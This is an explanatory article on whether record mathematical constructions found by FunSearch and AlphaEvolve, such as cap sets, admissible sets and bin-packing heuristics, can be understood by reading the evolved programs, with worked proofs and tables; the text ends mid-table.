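# Can anyone explain the record mathematical constructions found by AI?

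## What did the search systems find, and what would it mean to explain it?

An extremal construction is an explicit mathematical object that is as large, small or dense as its maker could get it under given rules. Examples include an arrangement of spheres around a central sphere, a set of points that avoids a forbidden pattern, and a recipe for multiplying two matrices with few multiplications. Mathematicians have long built such objects by hand and by computer, and they keep tables of records. Since December 2023, some records have come from search systems that pair a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with an automatic checker. The main such systems are FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind.

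A computer can confirm that such an object obeys the rules and measure it, so a record can be valid even when nobody knows why the object works. "Explaining" a record can mean several things.

### Why one object proves a bound

Many of these problems ask for the largest possible size of something, and one valid example proves a lower bound. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, reports an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11-dimensional space that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. This raised the lower bound from 592 to 593. Proving an upper bound is harder because the argument must cover every possible arrangement. The best known upper bound in dimension 11 is 868, so the maximum is between 593 and 868.

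When a problem asks for the smallest possible size, a single example proves an upper bound. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They note that in many of these problems the system could address only one of the two bounds, because it looks for examples and does not prove statements about all examples.

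The cap set problem shows both halves on a small scale. It concerns vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 or 2, added modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. Three distinct vectors lie on a line if they sum to zero, which happens exactly when their entries in each coordinate are all equal or all different. A cap set is a set of vectors with no three on a line. The card game Set uses the same rule in dimension 4. Each card has four features with three possible values each, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid set.

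Dimension 2 has nine vectors. The four vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, because three distinct vectors on a line must take all three values 0, 1 and 2 in at least one coordinate, and none of these four contains a 2. The largest cap set in dimension 2 therefore has at least 4 vectors.

To show that it is exactly 4, one has to rule out every set of five. Suppose five points contained no line. The nine points split into three parallel lines, each holding at most two of the five, so the lines must hold 2, 2 and 1 of them. The point that is alone on its line lies on three other lines, which together hold the remaining four of the five. One of these lines must therefore hold two of the four. Those two and the lone point fill the line, which contradicts the assumption.

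### How the systems search

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) introduced FunSearch in December 2023, with cap sets as the main test. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension 6. Brute force does not help beyond that, since dimension 8 has around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ candidates by the paper's estimate.

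The team wrote a short greedy program to build cap sets, rather than asking a language model for one directly. The program ranks all the vectors (6,561 of them in dimension 8), goes down the ranking, and keeps each vector that does not complete a line with two it has already kept. The result depends entirely on the priority function, the few lines of code that give each vector its rank. At first, this function returned 0 for every vector.

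FunSearch improves the priority function in a loop. It draws two programs from a database, favouring short, high-scoring ones, and puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds only the heading of a version 2, and the language model writes the rest. Then the evaluator, a fixed program that the researchers supply beforehand, runs the new version and scores the resulting object. FunSearch discards programs that crash, take too long or build something invalid, and stores the others with their scores for use in later prompts.

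A population like this can settle on one mediocre idea, so the database keeps several separate groups of programs. It periodically empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each from a good program in a surviving group. The results took on the order of a million samples from an ordinary code-writing model with no extra training on these problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea, and they do not credit it with much understanding of the mathematics.

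AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the same loop on a larger scale. For explanation, the most important difference is the amount of code. According to the comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch evolves a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language. In most of the 67 problems, the program AlphaEvolve evolved was a procedure to search for a good object rather than a description of one.

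The other differences explain why AlphaEvolve works on more problems. FunSearch needs millions of samples from small models and gains nothing from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with the strongest models available. A FunSearch evaluation has to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, while an AlphaEvolve evaluation can run for hours on many. FunSearch's prompts contain little besides earlier programs, but a user can give AlphaEvolve background and advice. Georgiev and colleagues found that an insightful hint from an expert almost always led to significantly better results.

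### Five things one may want from a found object

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, where the best earlier one had 496. Any two vectors determine the third vector on their line, so a computer can verify the record by going through the 130,816 pairs and checking each time that the third vector is not in the set. This check doesn't require trusting the language model. But the evaluator for cap sets is only a few lines long, and it returns the size of a valid set and nothing for an invalid one, so its only output for the new set is the number 512.

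A mathematician may want at least five more things. The set of all vectors whose entries are all 0 or 1, an old and very simple cap set, has all of them.

One kind of explanation is a simpler description. In dimension 4, this cap set has 16 vectors, and the phrase "entries 0 and 1 only" can replace a list of them. A short program can also replace the list if a person can tell from reading it which vectors belong to the set.

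Another is a proof that this object works, meaning an argument that derives the property from the description. The argument for the four points in dimension 2 does this, and it carries over word for word to the 16 points in dimension 4. An exhaustive check already guarantees that a finite object such as a cap set is valid, but a proof adds an argument that a person can follow. Numerical objects may lack even that guarantee. Georgiev and colleagues also searched for spherical designs, small sets of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. They accepted a set when its error fell below 10⁻⁸. They describe the results as high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to certify that an exact design lies nearby.

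An infinite family is a rule that yields a valid object for infinitely many problem sizes. For example, taking all vectors whose entries are 0 or 1 gives a cap set in every dimension n. The size of this set has a closed form, meaning an exact formula, which is 2ⁿ. A single record in dimension 8 comes with no such rule. It may be one member of a family that nobody has noticed, or a coincidence specific to that dimension.

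A general theorem goes further and covers all objects of a kind, whoever made them. The relevant one here is the product rule for cap sets. If A is a cap set of size s in dimension n and B is a cap set of size t in dimension m, then appending each vector of B to each vector of A gives a cap set of size s × t in dimension n + m. This works because if three distinct vectors in the new set summed to zero, their A-parts would also sum to zero. Three distinct members of A cannot do that, so at least two of the A-parts would be equal, and modulo 3 the third would have to equal them too. The same holds for the B-parts, so all three vectors would be identical, which contradicts the assumption that they were distinct. Applying this rule repeatedly to the two-element cap set {0, 1} in dimension 1 gives the 0-and-1 family.

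Last, one may want a reason why such objects exist. The 0-and-1 family contains no line because a line that changes in some coordinate must take all three values there, and the family uses only two. That reason is nearly a proof in itself, but a proof doesn't always give a reason. Checking all 130,816 pairs proves that the 512 vectors form a cap set, but it doesn't explain why dimension 8 allows a cap set of that size or show whether it allows a larger one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues remark that, for cap sets in general, mathematicians have no consensus on what the right answer should be.

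The evaluator supplies none of the five, because it was designed to rank candidates quickly and keep out false ones. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a proof or a formula for the size of a construction, they used other AI systems or did the work themselves.

### A record that leaves the general question untouched

Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. Its size is about Cⁿ for large n, where the number C is called the capacity. Every cap set gives a lower bound on C through the product rule. A cap set of size s in dimension n gives one of size s² in dimension 2n, s³ in dimension 3n, and so on, so C is at least the n-th root of s. The 0-and-1 family gives C ≥ 2. Jordan Ellenberg, later a co-author of the FunSearch paper, and Dion Gijswijt proved that C is at most 2.756.

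The table below compares the cap sets in Romera-Paredes and colleagues. The sizes come from their paper, and the growth rate in the last column is the n-th root of the larger size.

| Dimension | Best earlier size | FunSearch | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 2.0801 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 2.1147 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 2.1411 |
| 6 | 112 | 112 | 2.1955 |
| 7 | 236 | 236 | 2.1827 |
| 8 | 496 | 512 | 2.1810 |

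FunSearch's record raises the rate for dimension 8 from about 2.172 to 2.181, but the decades-old 112-point cap set in dimension 6 gives a higher rate, 2.1955. The two can be compared directly in dimension 24, where the product of three copies of the new cap set has 512³, or about 134 million, vectors and the product of four copies of the older one has 112⁴, or about 157 million. A cap set in dimension 8 would need at least 540 vectors to exceed the older set's rate.

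The 512 vectors are a discovery about dimension 8, but applying the product rule to them doesn't improve the known lower bound on C. FunSearch did raise that bound, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, using different objects called admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets more effectively than the product rule does.

### How many of the 67 problems improved

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution "in a small way" in 23 of the 67 problems and matched earlier work in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), which leaves eight in which it fell short. The paper's abstract gives no counts, but describes the system as rediscovering the best known solutions in most cases and improving on them in several. The two accounts are compatible, though 36 is only just over half of 67, and 23 is a lot for "several". The May 2025 announcement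 had reported improvements in 20% of just over 50 problems and matches in roughly 75%. The lists of problems differ, so the rise from 20% to about a third doesn't measure progress between the two dates.

Each of Quanta's categories mixes unlike cases. Among the improvements, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924 in a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets. It also raised a lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961 in a problem on how closely a function's overlap with its own mirror image can resemble a flat block. Some of the 67 problems were already solved, so a match was the best possible outcome for them. One was the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical statement about Fourier transforms for which the bell curve is the proven optimum. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve at once or within two rounds, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the language model recognising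 the problem. Among the failures, the system reached 1.508 on a classical inequality of Hardy and Littlewood, where the exact constant is about 1.5675.

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University and one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of those areas, needed a day or two for each. According to the paper, AlphaEvolve does best with constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and it is probably the wrong tool where progress depends on a new and deep idea.

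## Why were readable programs supposed to help, and did they?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve return each object with a readable program that built it. The program might supply a description, a proof or an infinite family, none of which a score provides. Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented this as an advantage of FunSearch, writing in their abstract that its programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". This has turned out to be true of only some programs, and a program's length is a poor guide to how well people can understand it.

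### The argument for searching over programs

The largest admissible set in the FunSearch paper, which yields the capacity bound of 2.2202, has 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each, or about 5.7 million digits. The priority function that selects them takes fewer than 20 lines. Most lists of that length have no program nearly that short, because there are far fewer short programs than long lists. If a short program can generate a list, the list must contain regularities that the program uses, so reading the program should reveal them. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch, in a loose sense, looks for objects with low Kolmogorov complexity.

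FunSearch's starting program for cap sets is a good test of the argument. Its priority function returns 0 for every vector, and the greedy program breaks ties in dictionary order, so it tries 00…00 first, then 00…01, then 00…02. The result is the set of all vectors whose entries are 0 or 1. The program keeps all of these because no three of them lie on a line. It rejects any vector that contains a 2, because changing all the 2s to 0s gives one vector it has already kept, changing them all to 1s gives another, and the three vectors form a line.

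So the shortest possible priority function builds an object that people understand completely. But the rule "no entry is 2" appears nowhere in the code. To find it, a reader has to work out what the greedy procedure does with the ranking, which takes a small proof even in this simple case. With a more complicated priority function, the reader may have to resort to running the program and looking at the output.

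Searching over programs may also lead to better objects. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of finding a 50-vertex graph with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be described in short, elegant code. A search that adds and removes single edges can get stuck at any of countless irregular graphs that no small change improves. Many of those may not be describable by a simple program, so a search over programs would be less likely to end there.

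There is some evidence for this preference. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch five times on an admissible set in dimension 12, and three runs found a set of full size. All three were symmetric in the same way, although fewer than 1% of full-size sets are, and the score did not reward symmetry. The team attributes this to symmetric sets taking less information to specify.

The language model also matters, because it learned from code that people wrote. When the team replaced it with random edits to the code, the search was still over programs, but it did much worse. On a harder admissible set, in dimension 15, it stalled at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003 after more than 50 million programs. With the language model, two of five runs reached full size within about 2.5 million programs.

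Lastly, a program that takes the size n as an input can run at sizes nobody tested, so it might already be the rule for an infinite family of constructions.

### How FunSearch favoured short code

The priority function runs inside a greedy program, called the skeleton, that the researchers wrote themselves and kept fixed. This keeps the evolving part small, but its line count understates the length of the full description. For the set of 237,984 vectors, the skeleton is several times as long as the priority function. It also imposes a symmetry that the researchers had noticed in an earlier program, so the function has to pick only a fraction of the vectors.

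The skeleton was mainly meant to improve the search. In a comparison on the dimension-15 problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had the language model write code for the complete ordered list of candidates instead of a priority function. None of the five runs reached full size.

When FunSearch chooses programs for its prompts, it favours shorter ones only among programs with identical scores on every test input. It groups these programs into clusters and draws a cluster with a bias towards high scores, so a long program with a better score has the advantage over a short one with a worse score. Within the cluster, it draws a program with probability proportional to exp(ℓ/T), where ℓ is the negative of the program's length in characters, rescaled within the cluster, and T is a constant that controls how strong the preference for short programs is. No step of the procedure tests whether a person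 can follow the code.

*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of FunSearch for working mathematicians. Its example prompt for the language model includes the request "Try to make the code short."

It is less clear how well these measures work. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) lists several claims that "await assessment", including the claim that FunSearch's priority functions tend to be small. It also gives a reason to suspect that the method misses some simple functions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that they edited the published functions to make them more readable, removing unused lines, renaming some variables and adding comments.

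In their discussion section, Romera-Paredes and colleagues use "interpretable" to mean that the programs are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". That standard is easy to meet when the list has millions of digits. Ellenberg has made a stronger claim. His co-author Alexander Novikov reports in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Ellenberg called FunSearch's solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers" and said that he learns something when he studies them.

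### Reading two evolved programs line by line

The most detailed independent test of the claim concerns bin packing, a practical problem and the other main test in the FunSearch paper. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a heuristic, a function that gives every bin a priority, which beat best fit on the paper's test data. On the largest data set, with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's heuristic used 0.03% more.

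Herrmann and Pallez, scheduling researchers in France, asked in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) whether specialists could tell from the code why these heuristics work. They used a stricter definition of interpretability, from Been Kim and colleagues, under which a user must be able to "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Here the test was whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit.

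The first program, called c12, passed fairly easily. FunSearch evolved it for bins of capacity 150 and items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. Its 11 cases assign each bin a priority according to how much space would remain after the item went in. The priority is high if at most 7 units would remain. It is lowest just above 7 units, then rises slightly, to 0.99, above 21. An empty bin always qualifies for that last case, so the program never leaves between 8 and 21 units in a bin. Six of the 11 cases can be merged into one without changing the program's behaviour.

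The reason is that no item is smaller than 20, so the space in a bin with 12 units left is wasted. It is better to keep the bin open until an item comes along that fills it almost completely. This helps only if many more items are coming. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 used about 2% fewer bins than best fit with 500 items, but did worse on average with fewer than 90.

The second program, c14, was much harder. FunSearch evolved it for bins of capacity 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped distribution that here has an average of about 40. The program has only three lines of real work. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, the first line computes

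(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where c is the largest free space in any bin. The second line reverses the sign of this score for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Up to this point one can still follow the program: it uses an exact fit if there is one, and otherwise opens a new bin.

The third line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, so a bin's priority now depends on a neighbour that has nothing to do with whether the item fits. According to Herrmann and Pallez, reading the code didn't help them beyond this line, so they turned to experiments. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of worst fit, a rule that chooses the bin with the most free space. The two mostly made the same choice when both used a bin that already held something. But c14 often opened a new bin where worst fit used an old one, mainly when the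 item would have left less than about 20 units free in the old bin.

This led to a description of c14 in ordinary words. c14 places an item in a bin it fits exactly, if one exists. Otherwise it uses worst fit among the bins that would keep more than 20 units free, and if there are none, it opens a new bin. This description is only approximate, and the threshold of about 20 appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez say they would have needed the same experiments for a program whose code they could not see.

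They also looked at a heuristic from Evolution of Heuristics, another system, which evolves a plain-language description alongside each program. That heuristic is less opaque than c14 because it scores each bin separately, but they still found it largely hard to explain.

They eventually traced all three heuristics to one idea and wrote it as a rule with two thresholds, a and b. If placing an item would leave at most about a units free in some bin, the item goes in the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise, it goes in a bin that would have more than about b units left, chosen by a standard rule such as first fit (the first bin in the list that qualifies). If there is no such bin, it goes in a new one. They then tuned a and b separately for each distribution of item sizes.

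| Item sizes | Evolved program | Best thresholds | Average saving over the evolved program | Average saving over best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 20 to 100 | c12 | a = 5, b = 24 | 0.71% | 2.71% |
| Weibull, average about 40 | c14 | a = 1, b = 21 | 0.12% | 3.39% |

The savings over the evolved programs are small, but the simpler rule is no worse, and it also works on other distributions after retuning. All the experiments, including tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop. Like c12 and c14, the rule can do badly when there are few items.

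This is a serious problem for the claim that readable code brings understanding, but it does not completely refute it. The two-threshold rule generalises what Herrmann and Pallez had read in c12. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also described the basic strategy in 2023, which is to use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leave more room. Herrmann and Pallez added the thresholds, the connection with the smallest item and the conditions under which the strategy helps. They acknowledge that knowing in advance that something better than best fit existed may have helped them. As of October 2025, they had found no other work that built on the evolved heuristics themselves, although 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper.

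The comparison also suggests that length is a poor measure of simplicity. The program with 11 cases was the easiest to understand, and the one with three lines of arithmetic was the hardest. FunSearch favours programs with fewer characters, so it would favour c14's style over c12's whenever the two scored the same.

### Simpler code without a new record

FunSearch sometimes produced a simpler program for an object of a size people could already reach. In one case, from information theory, a noisy channel carries seven symbols, numbered 0 to 6 and arranged in a circle, and the receiver may confuse neighbouring symbols. The symbols 0, 2 and 4 are safe to use together because no two of them are neighbours. Two five-symbol messages are safe together if, in at least one position, their symbols are different and not neighbours. Using only 0, 2 and 4 gives 3⁵ = 243 safe messages, but cleverer choices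 give more. The Shannon capacity of the circle measures how many messages per symbol are possible in the long run, and a safe set of s five-symbol messages shows that the capacity is at least the fifth root of s.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch found a safe set of 367 messages, which equalled the best known size at the time and so left the lower bound on the capacity at about 3.258. The earlier method found a large set in a related graph, then used heuristics to turn it into a set for the seven-symbol circle. FunSearch's program works directly on the circle, which the team considered simpler and easier to interpret. An evaluator scores both sets 367, so the search does not detect this kind of improvement.

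Simpler code still doesn't explain why a construction works. The function for the seven-symbol circle is a short loop that combines neighbouring entries of the message with weights such as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The team lists the function without saying what the weights do, and describes interpretation as an opportunity for later work.

Another result shows that a simple program need not set a record. For an alphabet of nine symbols, FunSearch found a function that the team calls "surprisingly simple". It adds two remainders modulo 9, one from a weighted sum of all the symbols in the message and one from a combination of the first three. The function matches but does not beat the best known sizes for messages of three to seven symbols: 81, 324, 1,458, 6,561 and 26,244. It is short, uses familiar arithmetic and works for several message lengths, as one would expect from the argument for program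 search.

FunSearch did set a record for 11 symbols and messages of length four, with 754 messages against the previous 748. The function behind it is also short but harder to understand. It treats the symbols 9 and 10 as if they were 8, then adds up 81 different remainders modulo 9, although the problem has 11 symbols. The team doesn't explain why this works.

### Programs that work at other sizes for unknown reasons

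Ellenberg and colleagues tested whether evolved programs carry over to new problem sizes. The task was to choose as many points as possible from an n × n grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle, counting three equally spaced points on a line as one. They evolved priority functions on small grids and then ran them on larger ones. Every function did better than a random order of points, even on grids far larger than those it evolved on, but none set a record. A function evolved on the 9 × 9 grid placed 46 points on the 32 × 32 grid, where the maximum is 56.

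The authors then plotted the priorities as a heat map and saw that the function favoured points near the edge of the grid. A plausible reason is that these points are further apart on average. Three points form an isosceles triangle when a certain quadratic expression in the distances between their coordinates equals zero, and this tends to happen less often when the distances are large. The authors admit that this had not occurred to them until they saw what the machine methods produced.

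That is a real gain in understanding, but the readability of the code contributed little to it. The insight came from a picture, and point sets from every machine-learning method that the authors tried showed the same preference for the edge. They also wrote a priority function by hand that ranks points by their distance from the centre. It beat the random order too, but the evolved function seemed to do slightly better, so the preference for the edge may not fully explain the evolved function's performance.

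To find out, they joined opposite edges of the grid so that it had no boundary. The evolved functions' advantage over a random order became much smaller but didn't disappear. Something in the function from the 9 × 9 grid still helped on much larger ones, and the authors write that they "are not sure what it is". So a program can work at sizes well beyond those used to evolve it without its makers knowing why, even when they can read all of its code.

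### What AlphaEvolve's search mode gives up

AlphaEvolve's most common mode gives up much of the hope for readable code to get better mathematical objects. A call to a language model takes far more computation than a small change to a graph or a packing. If each call produces one program that builds one object, a conventional search can try thousands or millions of objects for every one that AlphaEvolve tries. When scoring is fast, that difference in number can outweigh any benefit of searching over programs.

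Georgiev and colleagues solved this with what they call search mode, in which the evolved programs are search procedures that hunt for one good object. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes a search procedure.
2. The evaluator gives the procedure the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, for example 100 seconds.
3. The procedure tries to improve the object, and may test millions of candidates without another call to the language model.
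4. The evaluator scores the procedure by the best object that it reaches, and that object becomes the starting point for later procedures if it is a new best.

Georgiev and colleagues describe the evolved programs as "improver" functions. Early in a run, the successful ones tend to search broadly. Later, when the object is already good, more specialised ones make fine adjustments. The final object often comes from a chain of these programs, each starting where an earlier one stopped.

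This means the code may no longer describe the object's structure. The last program in the chain may contain only a method for small corrections, and it might never get near the record without the object it received. For example, a program that constructs the 50-vertex Hoffman–Singleton graph must contain a rule for which vertices to join, but a program that swaps edges for as long as the count keeps rising could arrive at the same graph without one. The argument from short descriptions also fails, because a complete recipe for the object would have to include every program in the chain and any random choices along the way.

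Georgiev and colleagues accept this drawback. They write that the programs from search mode are not easy to interpret, but the final object "remains a well-defined mathematical entity for us to study". Mathematicians can still look for symmetries or patterns in it, as they would with an object from any older computer search. This has worked at least once, when an object from search mode inspired a paper by Terence Tao, a member of the team. The team also got much better results when it asked for search procedures than when it asked for constructions directly, and it used search mode wherever it wanted a good object and did not need a readable or general program.

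For the other cases, the team used generalizer mode, in which the evolved program must build an object for any given size n and the evaluator scores it over many sizes. The aim is for AlphaEvolve to find a pattern in good solutions at small sizes and turn it into a construction for all n. The team found this mode more challenging, but it produced some of their most exciting results, including constructions that led to general proofs. When they wanted interpretable programs, they let AlphaEvolve see earlier solutions only for small n, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

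Scoring over many sizes does not always have this effect. In the isosceles problem, Ellenberg and colleagues found that functions evolved on several grid sizes at once carried over no better than functions evolved on a single size, although using several sizes did help on the grid without a boundary. A program that works for every size may also still need explaining. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls an AlphaEvolve program for a permutation problem, scored on sizes from 10 to 50, that appeared to work for all n. He and his collaborators did not understand why it worked, and needed several days to "decompile" it into a construction that made sense to people.

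## What did people learn from FunSearch's cap sets?

FunSearch's cap sets are the best-known case of people learning something from an evolved program. The FunSearch team read two programs closely. Reading the first, which builds the cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, led to a compact description of that set. Reading the second, which builds an admissible set, revealed a symmetry that led to better lower bounds on the capacity. Neither reading produced an infinite family.

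### From the evolved program to a description

The evolved priority function takes a vector of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. Its output depends on where the zeros are and on whether entry 1 equals entry 7, entry 2 equals entry 6, and entry 3 equals entry 5. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call an equal pair a reflection.

Every vector starts with 8 points. A vector without zeros gets another 64, and its score rises by half for each reflection. A vector with zeros loses points for reflections in the first two pairs, and each zero multiplies its score by a factor that depends on how many zeros came before. At the end, all vectors get a bonus for reflections in the first two pairs. As a result, every vector with no zeros and at least two reflections scores at least 255, while vectors with zeros score at most 216.

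The greedy procedure therefore starts with the 128 vectors that have no zeros and at least two reflections. It keeps them all, because vectors made only of 1s and 2s can't form a line, for the same reason that vectors made only of 0s and 1s can't.

After that, reading the code doesn't help much, because the result also depends on which vectors the procedure has to skip. The team learned more by looking at the output. In their supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that, "to our surprise", the first 128 vectors contained no zeros. The next 256 had exactly four non-zero entries, and the last 128 had exactly five. A cap set is unordered, so this pattern was visible only because the program adds vectors in order of priority.

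The first 128 vectors are half of all the vectors without zeros. To find out which half, the team went back to the code, saw that it compares paired entries, and thought of counting reflections. The same count helped describe the other vectors, but these needed extra conditions, which the team found by studying the vectors themselves. The final description has four groups. The support of a vector is the set of positions where its entries are not zero.

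| Non-zero entries | Permitted supports | Further condition | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | all positions | at least two reflections | 128 |
| 4 | 8 listed supports | none | 128 |
| 4 | 16 other listed supports | exactly one reflection | 128 |
| 5 | 8 listed supports | at most one reflection, and no equal non-zero entries in the pairs 1–7 and 2–6 | 128 |

This simplification lets a person check by hand whether a given vector belongs to the set, without running a greedy search over 6,561 candidates. But the description still lists 32 supports, and a reader may still ask why it includes those and no others. The eight supports in the second row do follow a pattern. Each takes one position from each of the three pairs, covering all eight possible choices, and adds either position 0 or position 4.

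### How much of "why it works" this gives

The best comparison is the Hill cap, a 112-vector cap set in dimension 6 that has the highest growth rate of the small cap sets. It has a short proof, which is given in full in *Constructions for the cap set problem* (Pelupessy, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft.

The Hill cap consists of the 32 vectors that have no zeros and an even number of 2s, and the 80 vectors whose support is one of ten listed triples of positions. These triples form a block design in which any two positions occur together in exactly two triples. So any two triples share at least one position, and no three triples fit inside four positions.

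Suppose three different vectors of the Hill cap formed a line.

- If none of them has a zero, the argument about 1s and 2s rules the line out.
- If two of them have zeros, their supports overlap, so together they cover at most five of the six positions. In the remaining position these two vectors have 0 and the third does not, so the three entries can't sum to zero.
- If just one has zeros, the other two agree in an even number of positions, because both have an even number of 2s. Their sum then has an even number of non-zero entries, but it would have to cancel a vector with three.
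- If all three have zeros, every position in one support must also lie in another. Three different triples could do this only inside four positions, which the design excludes. If the triples are the same, the argument about 1s and 2s applies again.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe their 512-vector set as "strikingly similar" to the Hill cap. Both contain exactly half of the vectors without zeros, and in both the half can be identified by counting matches between mirrored positions. In the Hill cap, these vectors have an even number of 2s, so one or three of the three pairs match. In the 512-vector set, two or three of the pairs match. Both sets include vectors with zeros in exactly half their positions, with supports from a permitted list. But the 512-vector set also contains vectors with five non-zero entries, whose supports don't form such a tidy design.

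The team published their description as code, without a proof, but it is good enough to prove part of the result by hand. For example, the set contains no line through two vectors without zeros, y and z, and a third vector x with support 0, 1, 2, 3. On such a line, where x is zero, one of y and z must be 1 and the other 2. Where x is not zero, all three must be equal. So y and z agree in positions 0 to 3 and differ in positions 4 to 7. Each of the three pairs of positions has one position in each half, so a pair that matches in y does not match in z, and vice versa. Together, y and z therefore have exactly three matching pairs, or reflections, but each vector needs at least two to belong to the set.

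The same count gives exactly three for the other supports in the second row of the table, and at most three for the vectors in the last two rows. This gives a reason for the condition "at least two reflections" and shows what the conditions in the lower rows are for. Lines with one zero-free vector, or none, need more cases, and a reader of the paper has to rely on the computer check for these. The argument also doesn't explain why the group with five non-zero entries fits in dimension 8.

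It also doesn't extend to other dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest studying whether constructions like these generalise, but they don't offer a rule. The set was hard to find even in dimension 8, where only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. The earlier record of 496 came from theory. According to Pelupessy, that set is the double of a related object with 248 points.

### How an admissible set gives large cap sets

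FunSearch improved the capacity bound with a method that was already almost 20 years old. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) set the previous record with the same method, which it credits to Yves Edel, who built on work by Calderbank and Fishburn. The product rule gives a single product, while Edel's method takes the union of many different products in the same dimension. The union is much larger, but vectors from different products might form a line. An admissible set specifies a collection of products for which this cannot happen.

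The construction uses three cap sets in dimension 6. A₀ consists of the 12 vectors with a single non-zero entry. A₁ is the Hill cap, and A₂ is a second copy of the Hill cap that uses the ten triples A₁ does not. Two vectors from A₀ and one from A₁ or A₂ never sum to zero, because the two from A₀ have at most two non-zero entries between them and the third vector has three or six. Three vectors, one from each set, also never sum to zero.

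Each vector in an admissible set is a recipe for one product. For example, (1, 0, 2) stands for A₁ × A₀ × A₂, which lies in dimension 18. A set of recipes is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. For any two recipes, there is a position where the first has 0 and the second does not, and another position where the second has 0 and the first does not.
2. For any three recipes, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2.

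Together with the product rule, these conditions ensure that no three of the vectors form a line. The product rule covers three vectors from the same product. If two vectors come from one product and the third from another, condition 1 gives a position where the first two have parts in A₀ and the third has a part in A₁ or A₂, and those parts can't sum to zero. If the vectors come from three different products, condition 2 gives a position where their parts can't sum to zero.

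In the simplest admissible sets, each recipe has one 0, with only 1s before it and only 2s after it. With three positions, the recipes are (0, 2, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). With k positions there are k recipes, each giving a product of size 12 × 112ᵏ⁻¹, so the union has size 12k × 112ᵏ⁻¹. This is larger than the plain product, 112ᵏ, when 12k exceeds 112, so k must be at least 10. With k = 25, the union is 2.68 times as large as the plain product, and the growth rate rises from 2.1955 to 2.2100.

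Better bounds come from using the method twice. After the staircase step, the new union can take the place of A₀, and products of k copies of A₁ and of A₂ can take the place of the other two sets. One then applies a second admissible set, with m positions and exactly w non-zero entries in every recipe. Condition 1 prevents two recipes from having the same support, so there are at most as many recipes as ways to choose w positions out of m. This number is the binomial coefficient C(m, w). An admissible set that reaches it has full size, and its name is I(m, w). The name A(m, w) here stands for a set that falls short. With a full-size set, the final cap set has dimension 6km and size

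C(m, w) × (12k)ᵐ⁻ʷ × 112ᵏᵐ⁻ᵐ⁺ʷ.

FunSearch's first success was a full-size I(12, 7), which has C(12, 7) = 792 recipes. With k = 7, the formula gives a cap set in dimension 504 of size 792 × 84⁵ × 112⁷⁹. Since 84 is three quarters of 112, the size equals 112⁸⁴ × 792 × (3/4)⁵, or about 188 times the product of 84 copies of the Hill cap. Its 504th root, 2.21844, is a lower bound on the capacity by the product rule.

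The table gives the successive bounds, from the figures in Tyrrell, Pelupessy, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues.

| Found by | Admissible set | Dimension of the cap set | Lower bound on the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edel, 2004 | I(10, 5) | 480 | 2.21739 |
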